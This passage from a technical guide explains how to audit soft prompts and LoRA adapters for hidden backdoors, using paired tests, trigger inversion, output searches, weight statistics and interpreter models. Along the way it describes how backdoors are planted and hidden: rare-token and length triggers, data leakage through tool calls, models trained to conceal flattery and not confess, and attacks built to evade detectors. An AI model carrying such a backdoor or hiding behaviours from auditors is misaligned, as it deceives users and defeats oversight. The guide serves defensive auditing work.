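An auditor who can't read a soft prompt can still run the base model with and without it. If nothing else changes between the two runs, any difference in behaviour comes from the prompt. The buyer of a whole model often can't make this comparison because they have no clean version of the model. However, testing only covers the inputs somebody tried.

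### The paired test

The auditor runs every test input in three conditions:

1. The base model alone.
2. The base model with a text prompt that states what the artifact is supposed to do. This can be the maker's source text or the advertised description, rewritten as an instruction.
3. The base model with the artifact.

The auditor keeps the chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and tools the same throughout. If a tool stores records, as a database does, the auditor resets it between runs. If the final system will use random sampling, each input needs several runs per condition.

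Testing the model with a written instruction in place of the artifact helps to explain the differences. Suppose a soft prompt for concise answers also makes the model leave out safety warnings. If the written instruction "be concise" has the same effect, the omission probably results from asking for concise answers. If it doesn't, the soft prompt has an effect that is missing from its description.

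The auditor should compare results input by input. When Tao and colleagues trained their household-task prompt, 48 of the 134 games went from a loss to a win and one went from a win to a loss. If training had made no difference, each of those 49 games would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of such a lopsided split would be about 2 in 10 trillion. When Tao and colleagues applied this calculation, called McNemar's test, to the randomly altered prompt, they got a p-value of 0.23, so its five extra wins could easily be luck.

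An auditor looking for harm should pay most attention to inputs where the artifact made the results worse. A prompt that fixes 48 games and breaks one has the same net gain as a prompt that fixes 60 and breaks 13, but the second leaves the auditor 13 failures to investigate instead of one.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | The advertised task, on examples the maker did not supply | The score is far below the maker's claim |
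| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones on similar subjects | The model answers requests that it refuses without the artifact |
| Bias | Pairs of inputs that differ only in a name, group or company | The gap within pairs grows |
| Leakage | Requests for training records, and invented secrets placed in the context | Personal details or an invented secret appear in the output |
| Tool calls | Tasks with every call logged, including tasks that need no tools | The model makes extra calls or sends data somewhere new |
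| Output probabilities | The same text, scored with and without the artifact | Large shifts on inputs unrelated to the task |

Searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" is a quick way to detect refusals, but it counts garbled answers as compliance, so somebody should read a sample of the answers.

The main measure of bias is how much the soft prompt changes the gap between ratings. Suppose the base model rates two résumés that differ only in the name at 7.0 and 6.9, and with the soft prompt it rates them at 7.5 and 6.4. The prompt has widened the gap from 0.1 to 1.1, adding one point of bias, even though the average rating is the same.

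Tool calls need their own log because a task score may not reflect them at all. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes models with a backdoor that sends out private data through tool calls when certain words appear together. The backdoor worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration, but the models' scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

Output probabilities can reveal a change that hasn't yet altered any answer. Suppose the base model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1%, and the soft prompt raises it to 20%. The right label is still the most likely, so every answer matches, but the wrong label has become 200 times as likely. A common measure of the whole shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

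*D* = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* with the artifact and *q*(*v*) is its probability without. *D* is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Both runs have to score the same text, because once two answers differ by a word, the later predictions are no longer comparable. A useful soft prompt will cause large shifts on its own task, so the auditor should look at the largest shifts elsewhere.

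### What a clean result proves

If the artifact passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. An artifact that fails on 1% of inputs would pass all 300 tests with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

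The limit holds only if the tests are independent, and 300 rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten independent tests than to 300. It also applies only to inputs like those tested. A backdoor's owner can send the trigger at any time, however rare it is in the auditor's sample.

To see how rare a trigger can be, suppose the auditor tests 10,000 inputs, each made of 50 tokens chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 128,256.

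- **One particular token** appears in about 10,000 × 50 / 128,256 ≈ 4 of the inputs.
- **One particular pair of adjacent tokens** appears in about 10,000 × 49 / 128,256² ≈ 0.00003 of them. The auditor would need about 336 million inputs to expect to see it once.

Ordinary test data contains many instances of a common pair such as "of the" but may never contain a rare token. An attacker who wants to avoid accidental discovery will choose a rare trigger, so testing on ordinary text can be even less likely to find it than testing on random tokens.

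Other evidence is more encouraging, because backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, one of the five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three, but Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. The data-leaking backdoors also activated on 0.1% to 0.3% of ordinary queries when the trigger was a combination of two or three words. At a rate of 0.1%, 3,000 ordinary queries would have a 95% chance of activating the backdoor at least once, though only an auditor who was logging tool calls would notice. However, these experiments used altered models rather than soft prompts, and an attacker can train a backdoor to ignore near matches.

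The trigger may be a property of the whole input, such as its length, rather than a word. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that activate when the input reaches a certain length. A test set of short questions would never trigger one, so the inputs should vary in length, language, format and subject.

### Letting an agent investigate

A person or an AI agent can follow up a suspicious answer, unlike a fixed list of tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent does this. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted the behaviours with LoRA adapters and trained the models not to confess to them.

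With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations. The best additional tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation, and every model had a behaviour to find, so these figures don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

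One behaviour works much like a trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when a tool made the model write the *user's* messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of two models that had it. An auditor could try the same method on a model with a soft prompt attached.

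None of the agent's tools let it query the unmodified base model for comparison. The recipient of a soft prompt can make that comparison, so the audit may be easier, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### Searching for a trigger

The most direct way to find a trigger is to try every token in the vocabulary. For a model with 128,256 tokens, this takes one run per token for each test sentence, which is feasible. *TokenScanner* (2026) does this to find triggers in adapters for image generators. It often returns tokens that are only similar to the real trigger, and most of these also set off the backdoor. A two-token trigger could be any of about 16 billion pairs, too many to try one at a time.

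*Trigger inversion* replaces this exhaustive search with optimization. The auditor chooses a suspected output *a*, such as the label "positive", and looks for a short text *b* that produces it whatever the rest of the input says. In symbols, the search minimizes

Σᵢ −log Pr(*a* | *xᵢ* with *b* inserted)

over a set of harmless inputs *xᵢ*. If a very short *b* changes almost every answer to *a*, the model may have a backdoor. The method suits soft prompts for classification, because there are only a few labels to try.

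Words can't change gradually, which makes the optimization hard. One method, PICCOLO, represents the unknown word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that PICCOLO ranked backdoored models above clean ones about 90% of the time (an AUC of around 0.9) on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored.

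The final report on TrojAI describes a US intelligence research programme in which teams competed to detect backdoors in models they had not seen. Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach. The best AUCs were 0.92 to 0.95 in five rounds on language tasks in 2021 and early 2022, and 1.00 in a 2024 round on large language models.

The false positive rate depends on where the auditor sets the threshold, so an AUC alone does not give it. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.92, a threshold that flags 1% of clean models catches only about 37% of backdoored models.

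### Searching for the output instead

A language model can produce any text, so the auditor can't list the possible outputs and search for a trigger for each. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. The method relies on a side effect of training. A model that has learned to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence will often complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger.

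1. Collect about 20 harmless prompts.
2. Take a token from the vocabulary and put it at the start of the answer to each prompt.
3. Let the model continue. After a normal first word, the continuations depend on the prompts. After the first word of a backdoor's output, they tend to be the same.
4. Repeat for every token, and flag the model if one sequence has a very high average probability across the prompts.

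Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models and report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods adapted to the same task. BAIT was also among the methods with a perfect AUC in TrojAI's language-model round. Most of these tests involved backdoors with one fixed output, which suits BAIT because it searches for that output. If a backdoor slants each answer about a company differently, there is no fixed sentence to find. BAIT also missed the length-triggered backdoors in *MetaBackdoor*, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models there.

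Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for both parts of a backdoor in text the model has memorized. They give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it write the rest, using 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases that recur and tests whether each one makes the model's output unusually predictable, changes it sharply and draws little attention from the rest of the prompt.

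According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The method also depends on the model leaking its training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried unprompted sampling on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. It is also unclear whether a soft prompt of 20 vectors would memorize its poisoned examples well enough to leak them.

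### False alarms and evasion

A search can find a "trigger" that nobody planted. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that the word "magnificent" naturally pushes a model towards the label "positive", so a scanner has to exclude such words. Models also learn accidental shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, and these caused persistent false positives in TrojAI. *DISTIL* (2025) warns that a search in image models may return adversarial noise, a pattern that fools the model even though the model did not learn it in training.

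An auditor who searches for a backdoor trigger may find one that works without learning what the attacker's trigger was. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search that mostly found garbled strings with little or no connection to the planted triggers. On average, these strings worked almost as well as the planted triggers, and in several cases they worked better.

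The auditor should run the paired test on each candidate trigger in all three conditions. If "magnificent" has the same effect with the text prompt as with the soft prompt, it is no evidence against the soft prompt. If a garbled string works only with the soft prompt attached, the weakness comes from the soft prompt, whether or not anyone intended it.

An attacker who knows about these searches can try to defeat them. Reese and colleagues describe one attack, GRASP, that reshapes how the model responds near the trigger so that gradients no longer lead the search to it. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that they almost never tested a defence against attackers who knew about it. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. TrojAI's perfect score for language models also came from a limited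 test, which used random sentences as both triggers and outputs. Despite that score, the TrojAI report's summary calls backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem.

### When the search supplies the answer

The auditor could make the search easier by optimizing vectors instead of words. But a few optimized vectors can make a model output almost anything, including content that was in neither the model nor the artifact.

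Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that soft tokens (also called virtual tokens) are an unreliable test of *unlearning*, the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model. Optimized soft tokens can bring back supposedly deleted answers, and some researchers had taken this as a sign that the knowledge was still there.

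Chen and colleagues applied the same attack to models that never had the knowledge. They used questions about invented authors and counted how many soft tokens they had to add to each question to get the chosen answer.

| Model | Soft tokens needed, Llama 2 | Soft tokens needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the invented authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on them | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on them, then made to forget (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

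None of the differences was statistically significant. The attack produced the answer just as easily with a model that had never been trained on that answer, because the optimization was putting it into the soft tokens.

They then optimized soft tokens to make the model produce strings of random characters, which it could not have memorized. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. With 94 possible characters, a random string of 150 contains about 980 bits of information, compared with about 17 for an ordinary token. So a model can use at least some of the extra capacity of a soft token. Some strings needed restarts, but none needed more than ten.

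A trigger search on a soft prompt can go wrong in the same way. An auditor who optimizes three vectors until the model insults a customer has shown only that three vectors can do this. Three precautions help:

- Search for ordinary tokens and keep the trigger short. Five tokens convey about 85 bits, too little to spell out a long answer by themselves.
- Look for a single trigger that works on many inputs, then test it on inputs that the search did not use.
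- Run the same search on the base model alone. If it succeeds as quickly there, the result says nothing about the artifact.

### Testing the exact combination

A soft prompt's behaviour is its effect on a particular model in a particular setup. Tao and colleagues trained a soft prompt for mathematics problems on a model with 4 billion parameters, then converted it for a related model with 35 billion. They expressed each of the prompt's vectors as a mixture of vocabulary tokens and rebuilt it from the larger model's embeddings of those tokens. The table shows scores out of 100 on LiveMath, the mathematics test, and DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents.

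| Larger model with | LiveMath | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 31.2 | 87.6 |
| The converted prompt | 15.3 | 93.0 |

The original mathematics prompt roughly tripled the smaller model's score, from 22.4 to 66.9, but the converted prompt halved the larger model's score. The document prompt was still useful after the same conversion, so an auditor who checked only that prompt might have concluded that conversion was safe. Each figure comes from a single training run, but converting in the other direction also lowered the mathematics score to below what the model scored with no prompt.

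The position of the prompt can matter too. On the smaller model, mathematics prompts scored 64.5 on average when trained for the part of the template where a written skill normally goes, and 50.0 when trained for the beginning. Position made almost no difference on a test of finding answers in supplied documents.

The surrounding text can be part of the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a *composite* backdoor that activates only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. Testing without the operator's real system prompt would miss it. The auditor should therefore repeat the main tests on the system as it will be deployed, with the exact model version, number format, system prompt, tools and any other artifacts. Any change to these is a reason to test again.

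The danger may also come from the base model. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) puts a backdoor into image classifiers that works only after the victim has trained a prompt for them. The attacker alternates between training a prompt as the victim would and adjusting the model so that this prompt and a trigger together produce the wrong answer. The victim later trains a separate prompt on clean data.

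The attack succeeded on 98.66% of pictures from one dataset when both a learned prompt and the trigger, a small white square, were present. With the trigger but no prompt, the success rate in a test with 1,000 classes was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model or random guessing. The attack also worked with kinds of prompt that the attacker had not trained for, and most of the altered models got past six existing defences.

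Nobody appears to have repeated this with a soft prompt for a language model, but it shows that the paired test assumes any fault that appears only with the prompt comes from the prompt. Testing the base model alone would have found nothing wrong, so the auditor would have blamed the prompt, and replacing it with a freshly trained one would not have helped. The recipient should get the base model from its original developer, never from the soft prompt's maker, and check its hash.

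### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptography limits what testing can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove two main results about an attacker who trains a classifier for someone else.

If secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, an attacker can take any classifier and produce a backdoored version that no efficient test can distinguish from the original by sending inputs and looking at the outputs. The backdoored version contains an extra circuit that reads part of the input as a message and another part as a signature, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. The attacker has the secret key, so they can make small changes to any input to give it a valid signature. Anyone else who found an input on which the two versions disagree would have forged a signature.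 This protects the backdoor only from people who can't inspect the weights, which contain the extra circuit.

The second result holds even if the auditor can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers only some simple kinds of model. One is a classifier whose first layer has random weights and whose last layer is trained. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

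In both cases the attacker builds the model. The maker of a soft prompt can't add a circuit to the base model, so the vectors would have to make the existing weights verify a signature. Prefixes mostly select skills that a model already has, and nobody has shown that a prefix can make a language model check a cryptographic signature. A model might do it by calling a tool, but the call would appear in the log. The second result depends on random weights that the attacker chose, and a soft prompt doesn't change the base model's weights. So neither proof covers a soft prompt attached to a model that the attacker did not train. Adapters are a less clear case because they do change the weights, but the maker would still have to fit the circuit into a small set of changes to someone else's model.

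The auditor cannot rely on that gap in the theory, since an unpublished method for hiding such a backdoor in a soft prompt may exist. An attacker may not need one, because a trigger of two rare tokens involves no cryptography and random testing would need hundreds of millions of inputs to find it.

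## Inspecting adapters and steering vectors

An adapter changes a model's weights, so it affects every token that passes through the changed layers, by an amount that depends on the token. A steering vector is simpler because software adds the same direction whatever the input. Auditors can analyse the numbers in both kinds of file without running the model, but so far, methods that run the model have usually found more.

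### What an adapter's numbers show

A LoRA adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as the product *BA* of two thin matrices. An auditor should work with the product, because neither matrix means much alone. For example, doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A* leaves the product, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged.

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the product into separate effects:

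*BAx* = σ₁(*v*₁ · *x*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂ · *x*)*u*₂ + …

Each term measures how far the input *x* points in the direction *v*, multiplies the result by the *singular value* σ, and adds that much of the direction *u* to the output. The number of terms is at most the adapter's rank. Here is an adapter of rank 2 for a matrix with three inputs and three outputs:

```
B = [2  0]    A = [0.6  0.8  0]    BA = [1.2  1.6  0]
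    [0  1]        [0    0    1]         [0    0    1]
    [0  0]                              [0    0    0]
```

The adapter's singular values are 2 and 1. The input (0.6, 0.8, 0) lies along the first input direction, so the adapter adds (2, 0, 0) to the output. The input (0, 0, 1) lies along the second, so the adapter adds (0, 1, 0). The input (0.8, −0.6, 0) is at right angles to both, so the adapter adds nothing to the output.

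A backdoor links a narrow set of inputs to a narrow set of outputs. It might therefore appear as one large singular value, with the trigger along *v* and the attacker's output along *u*. Two adapters can make changes of the same overall size but differ in how concentrated the changes are:

| Singular values | Overall size, √(σ₁² + σ₂²) | Share of the largest, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂) | Entropy of the shares |
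|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2.24 | 67% | 0.64 |
| 2.2 and 0.4 | 2.24 | 85% | 0.43 |

Entropy is low when one singular value's share dominates. But a benign adapter that adds one simple behavior could also have a dominant singular value, so an auditor can interpret these figures only by comparing them with those of known adapters.

### Detecting backdoors from the weights alone

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on this idea. It examines the adapter's changes to four attention matrices in one late layer of the model. For each matrix it calculates five numbers: the largest singular value, that value's share of the total, the overall size, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these 20 numbers into a probability,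 which is the adapter's score.

Researchers trained a separate backdoor detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model. The clean adapters covered eight datasets, including instructions, mathematics, code and film reviews. Each detector was tested on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters and classified all of them correctly.

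The detectors achieved the perfect score under favourable conditions. The backdoored test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, and the clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in training. The detectors were therefore never tested on an unfamiliar attack or an unusual but harmless adapter. The test set description also lists datasets for the clean adapters but only triggers and poisoning rates for the backdoored ones. If the ordinary training data differed between the two groups, a detector could have learned to recognize that difference instead of the backdoor.

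Even without these problems, a method that raises no false alarms in 50 tests could still have a false positive rate of nearly 6%, which would be far too high for a large hub.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the detector. An attacker who knew the 20 features could train the adapter to spread its malicious change over more directions or matrices. The researchers expect this to weaken the backdoor, but they did not test it and call robustness to such attackers an open problem.

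Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a different pattern after testing 19 statistics on adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The best statistic measured how much the size of the weight change varied across an adapter's 196 matrices, and it perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones. Most measures of concentration did little better than chance, and Lelle rejects the idea that a backdoor appears as one dominant direction. That conclusion may be too strong, because entropy, which also measures concentration, was lower in the backdoored adapters in one group of matrices and separated them well, with an AUC of 0.92.

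One of the two studies planted a fixed output, "HACKED", and the other made a classifier give the wrong label, so their backdoors may have left different traces.

Lelle's best statistic also failed on a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, where its AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.64. None of the other statistics reached 0.70. In the larger model, the random starting values affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. Poisoning shifted it by only 0.26 times the normal variation among clean adapters, compared with 4.2 times in the smaller model.

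The thresholds did not transfer between ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A hub could calibrate a detector for each combination of base model and rank, but the results on the larger model suggest that calibration will not always be enough.

### Reading the weight change as words

To learn what a suspicious adapter does, which a score doesn't reveal, an auditor can compare its output directions with the vocabulary, much as nearest-token projection does for a soft prompt. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the strongest direction in one matrix and checked whether a form of "HACKED" was among the 20 closest tokens. Its average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but at 1% it was almost always missing from the list. The detector still caught these weaker backdoors, so an auditor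 may get an alarm without a readable explanation.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave this kind of evidence to a language model, GPT-6 Astra. The models under review were versions of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 that write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a secret phrase makes the code contact a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

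A script summarized each weight change on one page with two tables:

- **Main directions.** For every layer, the script finds the strongest output directions of the change and the tokens that lie along them.
- **Answer tokens.** The script takes tokens from six example answers and passes each one's embedding through part of the last layer, once with the old weights and once with the new. That part is the *MLP*, which processes each position separately. The table lists the output tokens that the new weights favour most.

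In a typical backdoored model, the second table showed that the change favoured "invalid" at the token "test". The page also showed that none of the 22 clean reference models had this pattern. GPT-6 Astra read the page and a short brief on what the training was meant to change, then estimated the probability of a security-relevant change that the brief did not cover.

For comparison, it also read a page made by running the original and changed models on the six example tasks with their reference answers, without the trigger. The page listed tokens that were at least twice as likely under the changed model as under the original in at least three of the tasks.

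| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weight page | Flagged from the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers retrained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The weight page failed on adapters because the adapters changed only attention matrices. They left the last layer's MLP unchanged, so the answer-token table was empty. The table of main directions listed a form of "invalid" on seven of the 48 backdoored pages, but GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them.

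Bulut limits the conclusion to this page and the two LoRA configurations tested, and says the result does not show that reading adapters from their weights is impossible. The detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues has the opposite limitation. It measures only attention matrices, so it would have nothing to measure in an adapter that changed only the MLPs.

The output comparison worked without the trigger because the backdoor had also slightly changed the model's ordinary behaviour. The changed model still wrote the correct address, but "invalid" had become more likely right after it. This comparison works for soft prompts, as do the output probabilities in the paired test. It would miss a backdoor that affects tasks unlike the examples, and an attacker might be able to remove the side effect through training. One of the 48 clean adapters caused a false alarm, so the actual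 false positive rate could be nearly 10%.

GPT-6 Astra used the brief to distinguish unwanted changes from requested ones. When the brief allowed the new web address, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 retrained models with the backdoor. An auditor can likewise use the artifact's advertised purpose to judge which changes are unwanted.

The weight page was much less useful for other backdoors, even in fully retrained models. GPT-6 Astra flagged six of 15 models that sent an extra web request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. On the main backdoor, it did not do significantly better than a simple script that searched the same page for unexpected words in web addresses. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method, and says the backdoors were not designed to challenge the output comparison.

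### How far a trigger spreads

An auditor testing an adapter's behaviour does not always need to guess the exact trigger. Lelle trained adapters to recognize prompt injection, hostile instructions hidden in a text. A backdoored adapter labels such a text harmless when the text begins with a particular citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Adapters with and without the backdoor were about 96% accurate on ordinary inputs, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed it.

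Lelle then placed 42 phrases in front of the hostile texts. The table shows results for the adapter trained on the most poisoned examples.

| Phrase before the hostile text | Share labeled harmless |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Citations of other standards with a section number | 17% |
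| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The backdoor responded to the token "RFC" and largely ignored the structure of the citation, which Lelle calls *token-level generalization*. This helps an auditor who tests any RFC citation, but one who tests only similar-looking citations of other standards may see little effect.

To turn this into a detector, Lelle used 21 test phrases and calculated the average attack success rate and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A large gap suggests a narrow trigger, while a high average suggests a trigger that has spread. Lelle set the thresholds as low as possible without flagging any of four clean adapters.

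Each statistic flagged all 30 backdoored adapters when the exact trigger was removed but other RFC citations were kept. When every RFC citation was removed, the gap flagged 25 and the average flagged 26. All the adapters they missed had weak backdoors. The recall figures are encouraging, but four clean adapters are far too few to measure false positives. Even if none is flagged, the true false-positive rate could be over 50%.

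The behavioural detector transferred better than the weight statistic. With its thresholds unchanged, it flagged all six backdoored adapters tested on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and passed the one clean adapter. It also correctly classified all four adapters tested on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

On Llama, however, the adapters responded to the first word of the citation, "per", whatever followed it. In the two adapters where the backdoor worked well, phrases that began with lowercase "per" succeeded 89% and 96% of the time, compared with 6% and 10% for phrases that did not begin with those letters. An auditor who knew the trigger's subject but not which word the adapters responded to could easily test the wrong variations.

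When Lelle used a longer phrase made of common words as the trigger, the backdoor tolerated small changes in wording but responded to none of the other categories of test phrase, and the gap statistic failed completely. Test phrases should therefore vary individual words as well as whole citations, names and formats.

To locate the backdoor, Lelle also ran a backdoored adapter and replaced some of its internal outputs with those of a clean one. Replacing the final MLP outputs in four middle-to-late layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing the attention values in any four layers never brought it below 47%. This result comes from one pair of adapters, but it is a reason to inspect more than the attention matrices.

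### Training a model to describe the change

An auditor can also train a model to describe what an adapter does, as Kongsomjit and colleagues did for soft prompts. *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, which Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced, uses a second adapter for this:

1. Make thousands of adapters with known behaviours, and write down the correct description of each.
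2. Attach one of them to the base model together with a new adapter, the interpreter.
3. Ask a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and adjust only the interpreter, so that the model gives the correct description.
4. Repeat with the other adapters, then test the interpreter on adapters it has not encountered.

They trained an interpreter on 4,660 adapters that each made the model mention a certain topic, such as basketball, only when the input began with a secret code. On 100 new adapters for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the interpreter's descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5. Asking the model about its topic scored 1.21, and asking it 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The interpreter scored 4.58 with an unfamiliar trigger, an invisible character placed at random in the input.

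The interpreter identified the backdoor's hidden behaviour without being given the trigger. Goel and colleagues also trained a separate version to report the trigger, a secret code, but it failed on all 100 test adapters for each of five models. They suggest that identifying a possible output may be easier than working backwards to the one input that produces it.

The method also depends on knowing what kind of change to expect. An interpreter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on adapters trained on news stories, and the interpreter for news stories did no better on hidden topics. Every test adapter had a topic to report, so an auditor would first need to try the interpreter on clean adapters.

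### Recovering a written skill from an adapter

Some adapters replace a written skill document, which an auditor would want to recover. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) compared ways to do this. They used adapters generated by the network from *LatentSkill* and measured how many of the original document's key instructions appeared in the recovered text. As a check, they also ran each method with the adapter for a different skill.

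| Method | Runs the adapter? | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the training document that best matches the adapter | No | 26.9% | Not tested |
| Write from keywords and similar lines found through the weights | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Write from a learned encoding of all the weights | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Train a small writer on top of the adapted model | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
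| The same, with keywords and similar lines added | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The method in the third row recovered over a fifth of the instructions but did just as well with the wrong adapter, so it was producing typical skill documents regardless of the adapter. Without the wrong-adapter test, it would have looked as good as the method in the row above.

An adapter's weights reveal which skill it contains. For all 37 test skills, a network trained on the weights picked the correct document from 237 candidates. A simpler score, based only on keywords, distinguished an adapter's own document from the most similar alternative with an AUC of 0.905. An auditor could use such a score to check whether an adapter matches its label. But the score reflects only the general subject, so an adapter with one added malicious instruction might match just as well.

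Running the adapter recovers more of the wording, but the text still needs checking because about 39% of the statements in the recovered documents had no support in the original. Recovery was much better for adapters trained specifically to recite a document. At rank 64, these adapters yielded 90% to 93% of the prose instructions in 41 skills from an outside collection.

The method fails on another common kind of adapter. Adapters like those in Zhang and Qi's *Skill-to-LoRA* learn only from a model's answers, so training never requires them to produce the skill's text. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues made adapters in a similar way and recovered only 1% to 2% of the skill's prose, less than the 8% they got with a wrong adapter. Yet these adapters provided about half of the written skill's benefit. Failing to recover instructions from an adapter is therefore not evidence that it contains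 none.

For these adapters, an AI agent could run the base and adapted models on the same tasks, find the first step where they differed, and write a skill document from what it observed. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, these documents gave the base model 58% of the adapter's benefit, but documents written after studying an adapter for an unrelated task gave it 48%. The agent could therefore work out much of how to do the household tasks without studying the right adapter.

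The most relevant test for an audit used adapters with an arbitrary extra habit that no one could guess from the task, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent described the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never named the wrong one, while agents that studied only expert games or the base model never found either habit. These adapters showed their habits in over 80% of games, so the agent had many chances to notice them. A backdoor that needs a rare trigger would have given it few or none.

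The researchers also looked for the hidden habits inside the model. The words they took from the adapter's main weight directions did not help, because the same words ranked first for an adapter without the habit. The activations were more informative. When the researchers subtracted what three household adapters had in common, the word for the hidden command ranked first in one layer, though they chose that layer after seeing the results.

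These results also matter to people who compile skills to keep them private. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues warn that they should not treat a skill as secret just because they published only its weights.

### Undisclosed concepts in image adapters

Adapters for image generators usually teach one visual concept, such as a person, a cartoon character or a style of painting. The uploader may not say what the concept is, or may describe it falsely. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang et al., 2026) cites a study that examined 221,304 files on CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, and flagged 15% as targeting real people.

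*Concept auditing* starts with a suspected concept. One such method, PAIA, takes the concept's name and tests whether an adapted model has learned the concept. Image generators gradually remove noise to make a picture, and PAIA compares how the base and adapted models do this for the concept. A hub can use PAIA to check for a list of celebrities, but it must check each name separately and will miss anyone not on the list.

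SCOPE, the method that Qiu and colleagues developed, needs no list. It searches for a text prompt that makes the adapted model reveal its main concept:

1. Find the adapter's strongest input directions in the parts of the generator that process text.
2. Build candidate prompts from words, word fragments and phrases, and score how closely their internal representations match those directions. This does not require generating any pictures.
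3. Keep the best prompts, recombine and alter them, and repeat for 100 rounds.
4. Generate pictures from a shortlist with the base and adapted models, using the same random noise for both.
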